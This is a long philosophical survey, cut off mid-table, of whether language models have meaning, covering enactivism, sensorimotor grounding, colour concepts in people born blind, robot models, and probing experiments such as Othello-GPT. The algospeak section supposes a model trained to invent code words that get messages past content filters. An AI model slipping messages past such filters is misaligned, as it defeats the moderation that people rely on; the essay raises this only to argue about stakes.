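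Radical enactivists, led by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, hold that basic minds have neither content nor mental representations of any type, and Stendera distinguishes their position from that of Thompson and Di Paolo on this basis. Hutto and Myin argue that one thing can vary reliably with another without having content about it. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, for example, but they are not true or false. Hutto and Myin don't think natural selection provides content either. It can explain why frogs respond to flies, and why responding to a pellet is a failure, even if the frog has no state that is true or false.

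Hutto and Myin hold that content comes with social practices. People make claims, challenge them, correct them and give reasons for them, and a child comes to have thoughts that can be true or false by learning to take part. This answers the objection about bacteria, but it introduces a sharp break into a tradition that emphasises continuity between life and mind. They then have to explain how creatures without content could have started practices that have it. The view also changes the case against chatbots, because if truth and reference depend on public practices, lacking a metabolism does not by itself exclude a chatbot from having either. The question becomes whether producing sentences counts as taking part in those practices. A radical enactivist can reply that it does not, unless the chatbot can also be held to what it has said.

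Enactivists closer to Thompson and Di Paolo can reply that reference and truth are not the basic kind of meaning. A small boy who reaches for a hot kettle has a reason to avoid it before he knows any word for heat. When his mother says "hot", she draws his attention to something that already matters to both of them, and the word gets its use from many such occasions. This is a plausible account of how children learn to refer to things, but it doesn't show that a system could refer to kettles only if burns were bad for it.

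### Could a chatbot take part in a conversation?

Birhane and McGann argue that claims about the linguistic abilities of language models rest on the false assumptions that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture and that data can contain everything essential to it. Stephen Downes, who writes a blog on learning and technology, objects that he knows nobody who would call language models complete in either sense. His objection seems fair, since a model might learn a great deal about a language from an incomplete record of it. Birhane and McGann argue more convincingly that the models lack three features of human language: embodiment, participation and precariousness.

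On embodiment, they compare a chatbot to a video game that creates new landscape as the player walks. The land never runs out, but objects blur up close and reveal no further detail. Two people who misunderstand each other can point at something or try it out, but a person and a chatbot have no shared surroundings to check their words against. The comparison suits a chatbot that receives only text from its user. It is less apt for an agent that can read a thermometer on the user's kettle, although that agent still has no experience of heat to share with her.

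Birhane and McGann's evidence about participation concerns how the models behave. In ordinary conversation, according to research they cite, someone asks for clarification about every 84 seconds. They give no figure for chatbots, but they invite readers to recall how often one has asked for clarification, implying that this is rare. In another study they cite, over 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes ChatGPT produced were the same 25 jokes. Their observations date from about 2023, and developers have since replaced those models. Developers can also train a model to ask more questions, so a lack of questions in one generation is weak evidence of a limit on all such models.

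Birhane and McGann illustrate precariousness with "algospeak". Social media companies use automatic filters to remove or hide posts on topics such as death and sex. To get round the filters, people write "unalive" for "dead", "leg booty" for "LGBT+" and "accountants" for "sex workers". They do this because they urgently want to talk about these topics, and others understand the new words because they share the situation. Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words in response to suitable prompts, but doubt that it would do so spontaneously, because it is under no pressure to keep a conversation going. They argue that if models were under such pressure, we would probably already see signs of them steering conversations towards what they "want" to discuss.

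Training could produce similar behaviour without any urgency. Suppose developers rewarded a model whenever it got a message past a filter to a reader who understood it. Training would then encourage the model to invent code words, perhaps ones like "unalive". By Birhane and McGann's definition, the model would still have risked nothing. Algospeak therefore illustrates well why people change their language, but it is a poor test of whether a system has anything at stake, because a system without stakes might pass.

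### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros reach their verdict by going through the definition of agency:

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Makes its own components and membrane | Depends on people to build and maintain it |
| Normativity | Its own survival makes sugar good and poison bad | Developers set the loss and the rewards |
| Asymmetry in the interaction | Regulates its own movement and intake of sugar | Reacts to prompts, but partly steers itself when its output becomes new input |

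They add, on individuality, that it is hard to say what the system is. It could be the text the model is processing, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. Dependence on people cannot be decisive, since a newborn also depends on others to survive. But the newborn's body turns milk into more of itself, while nothing a chatbot does in a conversation produces or repairs the chatbot.

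Some of their evidence about norms is already doubtful. They say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, yet they also report that developers now build "reasoning" models to evaluate their own answers. Such a model may correct an error before anyone mentions it. Their more basic point still holds, which is that a wrong answer does not bring the model any closer to falling apart. One could object that evolution shaped the bacterium from outside, just as developers shape the model, but this does not answer the point, because the bacterium's need for sugar is a fact about its present condition, even if its receptors may come from its ancestors' history.

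Barandiaran and Almendros concede most on asymmetry. A model without additions runs only when prompted and stops once it has responded. They compare it to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers similarly give a model stored notes, plans and tools, and Barandiaran and Almendros agree that this makes it more of a source of its own activity. Leonard is plainly an agent even though he forgets everything within minutes, because he is still looking for the man who killed his wife, which suggests that memory is not the crucial difference.

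Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an automaton, a system that carries out complex operations without supervision but cannot set its own norms. They describe its output as "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that people accept, but not as purposeful. They call such a system a "library-that-talks". Alison Gopnik also compares models to libraries, but her comparison is mainly about where their content comes from. Someone could accept that a model's words have meaning and still agree with Barandiaran and Almendros that it has no purposes.

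Barandiaran and Almendros do not think this makes the models unimportant, because a talking library can change what people do. A notebook only stores a writer's thoughts, but a model that has processed her earlier work suggests the end of her sentence while she is writing it, and she may accept the words as what she meant. The text then seems to be hers although she did not write it. They call this "midtended" agency, halfway between intentions that form inside a person and the use of tools to extend her abilities.

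Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, gives the models a larger role. ("4E" stands for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended.) He calls them "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making through dialogue rather than through a body. He does not regard them as autonomous moral subjects, so his disagreement with Barandiaran and Almendros is mostly about what counts as taking part. A chatbot can take part if the activity only has to matter to someone else, but the original definition of sense-making requires that it matter to the chatbot itself.

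### Weinberger on care and risk

David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard, reaches a similar conclusion from Martin Heidegger's philosophy. The Vietnamese news site CafeF, in *Biết suy luận lẫn ghi nhớ*, summarised an extract that the MIT Press Reader published from his book *Beautiful Particulars* (2026). According to CafeF, Weinberger thinks calling present language models conscious does not even make sense.

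Weinberger starts from the idea that how things appear to people depends on what they are doing. An empty jam jar is a drinking glass to someone who has run out of glasses, and a vase to someone with flowers. Heidegger held that things matter to people because their projects and their lives are always at risk, and they know they will die. Weinberger adds that this circle of risk and care has to stop somewhere, and that it stops at the living body, which cannot help caring about pain, food and sleep. A body feels hunger or a stubbed toe without decoding a symbol.

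The jam jar illustrates the enactivist view more clearly than the bacterium does. A chatbot can suggest putting the flowers in the jar, but it has no flowers that will wilt. Weinberger's explanation is more demanding than Jonas's. If things matter to people because they know they will die, the explanation does not apply to a bacterium, and perhaps not to a small child. His appeal to the body avoids this difficulty, but the explanation then rests on the needs of a living thing, and awareness of death is not essential. The contrast between feeling and decoding is also open to doubt, since pain depends on signals in nerves just as a thermometer reading depends on signals in a wire. For the contrast to hold, the difference must lie in what the signals do for a body that can suffer harm. Even if the contrast holds, Weinberger's conclusion is about consciousness, and a system might have states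 about kettles without being conscious.

### The sense-making dilemma

Many enactivists expected machines without living bodies to fail at ordinary conversation, because it depends on a sense of what is relevant. Language models now hold such conversations. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that enactivists must therefore accept either that language models make sense of things without a biological body or that this kind of linguistic competence does not require sense-making.

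The paper responds to Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who claimed in 2024 that no AI system comes close to realising relevance. It argues that their claim owed much of its plausibility to the failures of earlier AI, and that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge. It also warns them against separating competence from sense-making, because this would undermine their central claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience. It therefore recommends recognising language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body. Enactivists could then work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

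To accept this proposal, enactivists would have to abandon their definition of sense-making, which rests on an organism's concern for its own continued existence. No one has identified such a concern in a language model. Calling the model a sense-maker because it converses well replaces the definition with a test of performance, which is what Searle accused the defenders of strong AI of doing. The proposal would be more convincing if it explained what is good or bad for the model.

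The alternative is less damaging than the paper suggests. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes an utterance's context, which includes the wider human use of language, from its "co-text", the surrounding words. Language models work only on co-text. But people produced those words while making sense of their lives, so the patterns in the words are intertwined with that activity, and a model that learns them can compensate remarkably well for the context it lacks. On this account, competent conversation does depend on sense-making, but on the sense-making of the people who wrote the texts.

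Durt's explanation also answers the worry about human thought. A pocket calculator adds without understanding numbers, but nobody infers from this that a child's understanding of numbers plays no part in how she adds. Similarly, a person's conversation may depend on her needs and experience even if a machine can produce the same sentences in another way. But enactivists do lose a source of evidence. They used to cite machines' failures as a sign that language requires a living body, and they cannot keep doing so while treating machines' successes as irrelevant.

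## Sensorimotor accounts: meaning from perception and action

Enactivists think meaning requires a body with needs. Sensorimotor theorists require only that a system perceive things and act on them, which a machine might do without being alive. Most people who know the word "sponge" have seen sponges, squeezed them and felt the water run out, whereas a chatbot has only read about this. Sensorimotor theorists think this difference affects what the word can mean to a person or a chatbot, but they disagree about why. Some say words get their meaning from stored perceptions. Others say perceiving is itself a skill, the mastery of how sensations change as one moves. Still others say meaning depends on a model of the world that the system learned by acting. A machine could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

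### Words linked to stored perceptions

Harnad proposed solving the grounding problem by connecting symbols to the senses, so that the word "sponge" would name whatever a learner's senses have taught it to recognise as a sponge. Some words can be connected indirectly, through descriptions. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise the first zebra she sees.

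Harnad's symbols are connected to perceptions but distinct from them. In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that concepts are themselves made of perceptual memories. In his account, when someone handles a sponge, she attends to aspects of the experience, such as the holes, the springiness and the closing of her hand, and her brain stores them. After handling many sponges, she can re-create these aspects without one. To judge whether a sponge would fit inside a cup, she partly re-enacts seeing one and squeezing it in.

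This is plausible for "sponge" but less so for "two". According to Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the current consensus is that human thought uses both representations tied to a particular sense and representations tied to none, and that the evidence on mathematics strongly favours the second kind.

A machine can easily link words to images. CLIP, a program from 2021, learned from captioned pictures. Training moved the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its own caption and further from those for other captions, so the vector for a photograph of a sponge ended up near the vector for "a sponge". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this training gives CLIP a little sensorimotor grounding, but deny that it makes CLIP's vectors refer to anything. They find nothing in this kind of training that would give CLIP the function of representing the world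 accurately.

### Perceiving as a skill

In 2001 Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued that a person perceives by using her practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. They rejected the idea that seeing consists in having a picture of the world inside the head. On their view, a sponge feels soft because it gives way when she presses it, and no single sensation in her fingertip amounts to softness. The sponge's image on her retina grows when she leans towards it and shifts when she moves her eyes. Sounds change with movement according to different rules, which O'Regan and Noë thought explains why hearing is unlike seeing. She must be able to use these rules but need not be able to state them.

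Researchers have built simple models of how a system could learn such rules. *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features* (2018) describes an agent that has access to the world only through two lists of numbers, one for its sensors and one for its motors:

s = [s₁, s₂, …] and m = [m₁, m₂, …]

The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings or its own body, so it has to work out what the world is like from how *s* and *m* vary.

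In *Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction* (2016), a simulated agent learns how motor commands transform its sensations. Suppose its sensor, like an eye, records more detail at the centre than at the edge. A hole in a sponge then produces one pattern at the edge of view and a different one after the sensor turns to face it. Because the same movement reliably turns one pattern into the other, the agent can discover that both encode the same feature. It uses what it has learned to choose its movements in a simple visual search. The paper leaves the emergence of semantics to future work. An agent could master such rules perfectly and still have no state that represents sponges as distinct from other things with holes.

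### The kitten carousel

The classic evidence that an animal's own movement matters comes from an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens mainly in the dark and put them in a lit drum with striped walls for a few hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around the drum in a harness, and a mechanical linkage passed its movements to a gondola that carried the other kitten. Both kittens therefore saw much the same changing scene, but only one made it change by walking.

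The kittens that had walked learned to put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and to blink at an approaching object. When Held and Hein placed them between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, they stepped down on the shallow side. The kittens that had ridden in the gondola did none of this reliably, although their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of moving freely in the light, they caught up.

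The result supports O'Regan and Noë, since the passive kittens had seen nearly everything the active ones had but could not use vision to guide their movements. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because Held and Hein tested whether kittens could act on what they saw, and a kitten might represent a drop without having learned how to respond to it. Boredom may also explain part of the difference, since a kitten that travels the same circuit whatever it does has little reason to pay attention. The quick recovery suggests that the passive kittens had developed vision but lacked practice in connecting it with movement.

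### A model that acting puts to the test

Other researchers emphasise how a system learns, starting from active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. According to *Active inference goes to school*, when sensation doesn't match prediction, the resulting prediction error can lead the brain to revise its prediction or to act. Suppose a woman picks up a sponge that she expects to be light, but it is full of water and her hand dips. She can conclude that the sponge is wet, or squeeze it until it is as light as she expected.

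Language models also learn by reducing prediction errors. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) argue that the similarity is limited because generative AI learns passively. A living creature's model has to capture and control what the creature senses as a result of its own actions, and each action tests the model. They consider this testing essential to genuine understanding.

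Acting is certainly a good way to learn about causes. Suppose a system learns from recordings in which people squeeze only wet sponges. Water follows every squeeze, so

P(water | squeeze) = 1

and the recordings do not reveal whether squeezing a dry sponge would also produce water. An agent with a hand can squeeze a dry one and find out. But the passive system would learn the same thing from a recording of somebody else squeezing a dry sponge, or from a sentence reporting the result. Human writing contains the results of a great many such experiments. The example therefore shows that acting helps a learner to choose its evidence, which falls short of showing that a learner who never acts cannot understand sponges.

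Pezzulo and colleagues also stress that living things use their models to stay alive, and so appeal to bodily need as the enactivists do. This requirement is separate from learning through perception and action, because a robot could learn from squeezing sponges even if nothing it learned helped it survive.

### What text conveys about touch and movement

Researchers have tried to measure how much of this knowledge a system can get from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 English words by people and by four models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some ratings covered non-sensorimotor features, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine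 what it stands for. The sensorimotor ratings measured how much people experience a thing through each of six senses or by moving each of five parts of the body.

Two people rarely give exactly the same ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individuals as their benchmark. For each model and each kind of rating, they asked whether the model agreed with a person significantly less than another person did. The results are clearest as a count of the comparisons in which they found no such shortfall:

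| Kind of rating | Comparisons with no shortfall |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as excitement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses, such as touch and smell | 4 of 24 |
| Movement, such as use of the hands | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. When Xu and colleagues averaged the ratings, GPT-4's correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad a word's meaning is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. A correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4 ranked the words exactly as people did.

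Another test compared how people and models organise words. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but when people consider all the senses together, they find pasta more similar to noodles than to roses. The OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor ratings, but much worse on movement. The Google models also did worse on the senses and movement than on the non-sensorimotor ratings, but about equally badly on both.

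Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement was so hard for the models. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, a model could in principle learn about movement from more or better text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Does seeing pictures help?

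GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how closely each kind of rating was associated with vision, and compared this with the newer model's improvement over the older one in each pair. Ease of imagining is closely associated with vision, whereas taste is hardly associated with it. The strength of this association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent for Gemini over PaLM. The improvement extended to touch, as one would expect if a system can partly work out how things feel from how they look.

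The pattern suggests that images helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways that the companies did not disclose. In one of their own checks, Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which is evidence against images explaining most of the improvement. Either training on images or better training on text may therefore improve such ratings.

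The OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023, and larger models have since given answers closer to people's when researchers ask directly about these features. But when models produce words freely, they still do not draw on sensory features as people do. A model can answer a question about how a sponge feels, yet give that feel less weight than a person would when producing words associated with "sponge".

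Even simpler systems pick up some of this information. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) starts with word vectors learned only from which words occur together, and trains a small program to turn each vector into ratings for the senses and movement. For all eleven kinds of rating, the program's predictions were closer to people's ratings than a baseline that gave every word the average rating. That baseline is easy to beat, but the result shows that text carries information about the senses. The researchers supplied the connection between that information and the senses by training the program on human ratings.

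#### What the ratings measure

At first, the models responded that they had no body and couldn't experience anything. Xu and colleagues then asked how far "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings therefore measure how much information a system has about human experience, not whether it has any experience or whether its word "sponge" refers to sponges. A model could give perfect ratings without satisfying any of the sensorimotor accounts. Poor ratings wouldn't rule out reference to sponges either, since someone who has never touched velvet can still refer to it.

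### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind are a useful comparison because only sight can reveal that something is red. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with little or no vision from birth represented colour concepts in much the same way as sighted people. They know, for example, that red is more like orange than like green. People born blind know far more about colour than the blind man in John Locke's story, who decided that scarlet must be like the sound of a trumpet.

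People born blind don't seem to learn what things look like mainly by memorising descriptions. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people about the appearance of animals. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour, even though sighted people find colour the easiest of these to put into words. The blind participants seemed to reason from the kind of animal, so they might infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal. In later work, Bedny's group found that blind and sighted people reason alike about why things have the colours they do. Both think two lemons are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, even if the blind participants are less sure what colour a lemon is.

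This is strong evidence against the view that someone must have seen colours to have any concept of them, but it does not show that a system with no senses at all could have such concepts. A person born blind can touch a lemon, smell it and cut it open, so she can connect what others tell her about its colour with a fruit she knows through other senses. A text-only model has no such contact with the fruit. The case of the blind therefore supports a modest version of the sensorimotor view, in which direct contact with some things lets a person learn about many others through language.

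### A recording of everything people feel and do

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that sensorimotor links only connect representations to other representations. They imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and every movement she makes. Millions of people have one from birth. Engineers train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before. Given a few seconds of a recording in which a woman reaches for a sponge, the S-model can produce a convincing continuation, including the feeling of the wet surface and the commands to her fingers.

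The S-model's representation of the word "sponge" would have rich connections to sight, touch and movement. But the model learns as a language model does, by predicting the next item in data that people produced, and it has never touched a sponge. If a language model's lack of direct contact with the world prevents it from referring to anything, the same must be true of the S-model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

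The argument is effective against the idea that meaning comes from stored perceptions, because the S-model stores everything that Harnad or Barsalou could require. Its force against the other accounts is doubtful, because the S-model's predictions don't affect what it senses next. If it wrongly predicts that a sponge will be light, the recording continues, and somebody else's hand dips under the weight. In a closed loop, the system's own movement produces its next sensation, and a bad prediction can make it drop the sponge.

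Like the S-model, the kitten in the gondola saw the results of movements that another made, but it had no access to the motor commands. The S-model has a complete record of both the commands and the sensations, so it could learn how movement changes sensation, which the passive kitten could not. The experiment therefore does not show that a learner with a full recording of both sides of the sensorimotor loop must also take part in the loop.

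Coelho Mollo and Millière allow, as they do with RT-2, that acting can help produce reference when its success or failure shapes training. They also give the example of an agent in a simulated room, built by Felix Hill and colleagues in 2020. When the agent looks at an unfamiliar object, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". The program then moves the objects around and tells the agent to pick up a dax, and the agent gets a reward only if it picks up the right one. Its state for "dax" has to track an object in the room, not just a word that tends to follow other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent refers to things in its simulated world, and on this they agree with the defenders of closed loops. The two sides differ over whether the loop matters in itself or only as one way for a system to acquire the right functions.

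### Thought without senses

Critics often argue that language models do not genuinely think because they lack senses. Chalmers rejects the premise that genuine thought requires senses, and defends the possibility that a system could think without ever having sensed anything. If such a system is possible, perception is not necessary for all meaning.

To make that claim as hard as possible to refute, Chalmers counts almost anything as sensing. A being senses if it receives input from its surroundings, has sensory experience or has picture-like representations. A "pure thinker" would have none of these and would never have been able to sense. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created in mid-air, unable to see and with his limbs held apart so that they could not feel one another. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. Chalmers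 points out that the man is not quite a pure thinker, since he has working senses that he is not using.

Chalmers gives the example of an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that what is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several such reasons and finds none convincing. For example, even if all human concepts were made of perceptual memories, a machine's concepts need not be, as Barsalou himself allows. The evidence about the body's role in thinking suggests only that some thinking involves the body.

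Someone could still object that thinking might depend on sensing in a way nobody can discover by imagining cases, just as people could once imagine water without hydrogen. Chalmers replies that a system that did everything that seems essential to thinking, but lacked some hidden ingredient of human thought, would be on a par with thinkers in most ways that matter. His reply is reasonable for arithmetic, where the quality of a proof doesn't depend on what it is like to produce it.

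His example does less to explain how a system without senses could think about sponges. Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would be significantly limited in what it could think about, and that a concept such as *red* may be partly sensory. He doesn't claim that language models are pure thinkers, since they have inputs and outputs. A sensorimotor theorist can therefore accept that some thought doesn't require senses and still maintain that thought about sponges does.

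Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, makes the opposite objection, that sensorimotor theories require too little. A body, cameras and a model of the world may make a system better at connecting words with things, which he calls functional grounding. But he argues that none of this explains why a word should mean anything to the system itself, and that this kind of meaning plausibly requires conscious experience, such as seeing the redness of blood or feeling the pain of a toothache.

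In support of this, Masi describes a well-known drawing that can look like a vase or like two faces. The lines stay the same while a viewer switches between the two, so he concludes that the meaning is not in the lines and that a mind must supply it. The drawing shows that a pattern can have more than one interpretation, but not that the interpreter has to be conscious, since an image-recognition program could also classify it as a vase on one occasion and as faces on another. Masi additionally requires that meaning be present in experience. On this view, no test of how a robot sees or handles a sponge could settle whether "sponge" means anything to the robot.

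### Robots that see, read and move

Sensorimotor accounts now apply to real machines. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the sponge in the sink", and produces commands for a robot's arms. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of people steering robots through household tasks. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

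Such a robot goes some way towards what Harnad wanted, since it links the word "sponge" to how sponges look and to the movements for picking one up. It is less certain that the robot uses the word. *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 test of several of these models on simulated tasks, found that rewording an instruction made little difference to them, and that they often ignored the instruction altogether. If a robot picks up the sponge because that is what usually happens in similar scenes, the link between the word and the sponge doesn't affect what it does. A good test would put a sponge and a cup in the same scene and vary only which one the instruction names.

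The robot has only part of the skill that O'Regan and Noë describe. Once it is running, each movement changes what its cameras record, and it uses the new images to adjust its next movement. But in the same tests, success rates could fall from 95 per cent to below 30 when the researchers made modest changes, such as moving the camera. A system that had mastered how its view changes with movement should cope better with a shifted viewpoint. Many of these robots also rely on cameras and joint positions, with no sense of touch in their fingers, so on O'Regan and Noë's account they cannot feel that a sponge is soft when they squeeze it.

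A robot trained only on demonstrations does not meet the requirement that a system learn by acting. A person chose every movement in the recordings, and the model learned to predict them, much as the S-model would. This changes when the robot also learns from its own attempts. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence described a successor, π\*0.6, that improved by practising tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. People marked the attempts as successes or failures and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. On some of the hardest tasks, this training roughly halved the failure rate. The model's states then depend partly on what happened when the robot moved. However, people still set the tasks and decided what counted as success, and the robot did not choose actions to test its expectations.

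V-JEPA 2, a model Meta released in 2025, makes it doubtful that learning by acting is necessary even for useful predictions about action. After training on more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, it could predict how a camera's view would change if an arm moved in a certain way. To pick something up, it compares the predicted results of several movements and chooses the one that brings the view closest to a picture of the goal. It did this with arms in laboratories that had contributed no training data, so it was relying on what it had learned from recordings of other robots.

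Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that this is competent control without understanding, because the system never had to find out for itself where its model was wrong. But if the system handles sponges as well as a robot that learned by trial and error, they need some other evidence that it lacks understanding. A better argument for learning by acting would be a task that a system can't learn from any number of recordings but can learn with a little practice. The kittens that rode in the gondola come close, but they had only the visual half of the recording, without the motor commands.

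## What experiments on models' internal states show

A chatbot that writes "The kettle is hot" might be keeping track of the kettle in the conversation, or it might only have learned which words tend to follow which. The sentence is the same either way, so researchers study the model's activations, the vectors it calculates as it reads a text. They can record these vectors, alter them and run the model again to see what changes.

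### Three tests for a representation

Millière and Buckner explain how to test whether a model's activations represent something, using the example of grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", because "keys" is plural. There are three tests:

- **Information.** Researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to tell from the activations alone whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe is right about new sentences, the activations carry that information.
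- **Use.** The model might carry the information without using it. Researchers therefore remove or reverse the information about number and leave the rest alone. If the model now predicts "is", it was relying on that information.
- **Error.** Suppose the model predicts "is" when nobody has interfered. If it has misrepresented the subject, the probe should read "singular", and switching the state to "plural" should make the model predict "are". If the probe already reads "plural", the mistake arose somewhere else.

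Even if a state passes all three tests, what it represents can remain unsettled. For example, testing the mechanism of Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine cannot settle which coins the machine is supposed to accept. Similarly, researchers must decide what value the state ought to have before they can run the error test. A theory of content has to supply that standard, for instance by appealing to what training selected the state to do. The experiments can then show whether a model meets the theory's other requirements.

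### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares played, such as F5, D6, C3, so a reader has to work out the colour of each disc from the whole sequence.

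Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Nothing in its input indicated that there was a board, or that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Because these moves were random, the second version could do no better than spread its probability over the legal ones.

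After training on the random games, the model's preferred move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent after training on the championship games and 93.29 per cent without training. Memorisation doesn't explain the low error rate, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

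#### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. The best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares for the version trained on random games and 9.4 per cent for the version trained on championship games. Probes of the same kind misclassified about a quarter of squares when applied to an untrained network.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers the possibility that the activations contain only the list of moves, and that such a probe has learned the rules of Othello and calculates the board from the list. The poor results on the untrained network count against this. Success with a linear probe would be better evidence, because a linear probe only adds up the activations with different weights and could hardly work out a series of captures. But Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed,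 with error rates above 20 per cent.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. Those probes were trained to detect black and white, but the model classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, so a white disc switches between "mine" and "yours" each turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares.

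#### Changing the board

To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations in the middle of a game until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. Changing a disc alters which moves are legal. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged.

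They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially good evidence that the model uses a representation of the position, because no game in its training data could have shown which moves are legal on such boards. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc from the model's representation of the board by adding the vector for "empty".

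The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned similar features of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that matches those features to the board without supervision.

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a system trained to predict sequences can learn only which items tend to occur together. It is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text about physical things such as kettles, because the moves in a game determine the position, whereas a text about a kettle doesn't determine how hot the kettle is.

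### Rules of thumb and impossible streets

Nanda and colleagues found that even in Othello, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, it uses shortcuts that don't require the full board. Changing its representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

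According to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests that Othello-GPT has learned a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together give reliable predictions. This counts against the model applying one compact procedure to the whole board. But it doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the board, since local rules could produce one and experiments show that the model uses the information the probes read.

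In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a more serious criticism. They first show that a program can score highly for legal moves without any information about the board. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full, and any column with space left is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

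Their own tests look further ahead. Let *L*(*s*) be the set of continuations that a model accepts after a sequence *s*. If two sequences *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same situation, then a model that has grasped the situation should satisfy

*L*(*s*₁) = *L*(*s*₂)

because how the situation came about makes no difference to what can happen next. If the two sequences lead to different situations, the model should accept the continuations that are possible after one and impossible after the other.

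They trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they converted into lists of directions such as "east" and "north". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest given simulated traffic, and some from random wandering:

| Training routes | Probe identifies the intersection | Same situation treated alike | Distinguishing continuations recognised |
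|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% |

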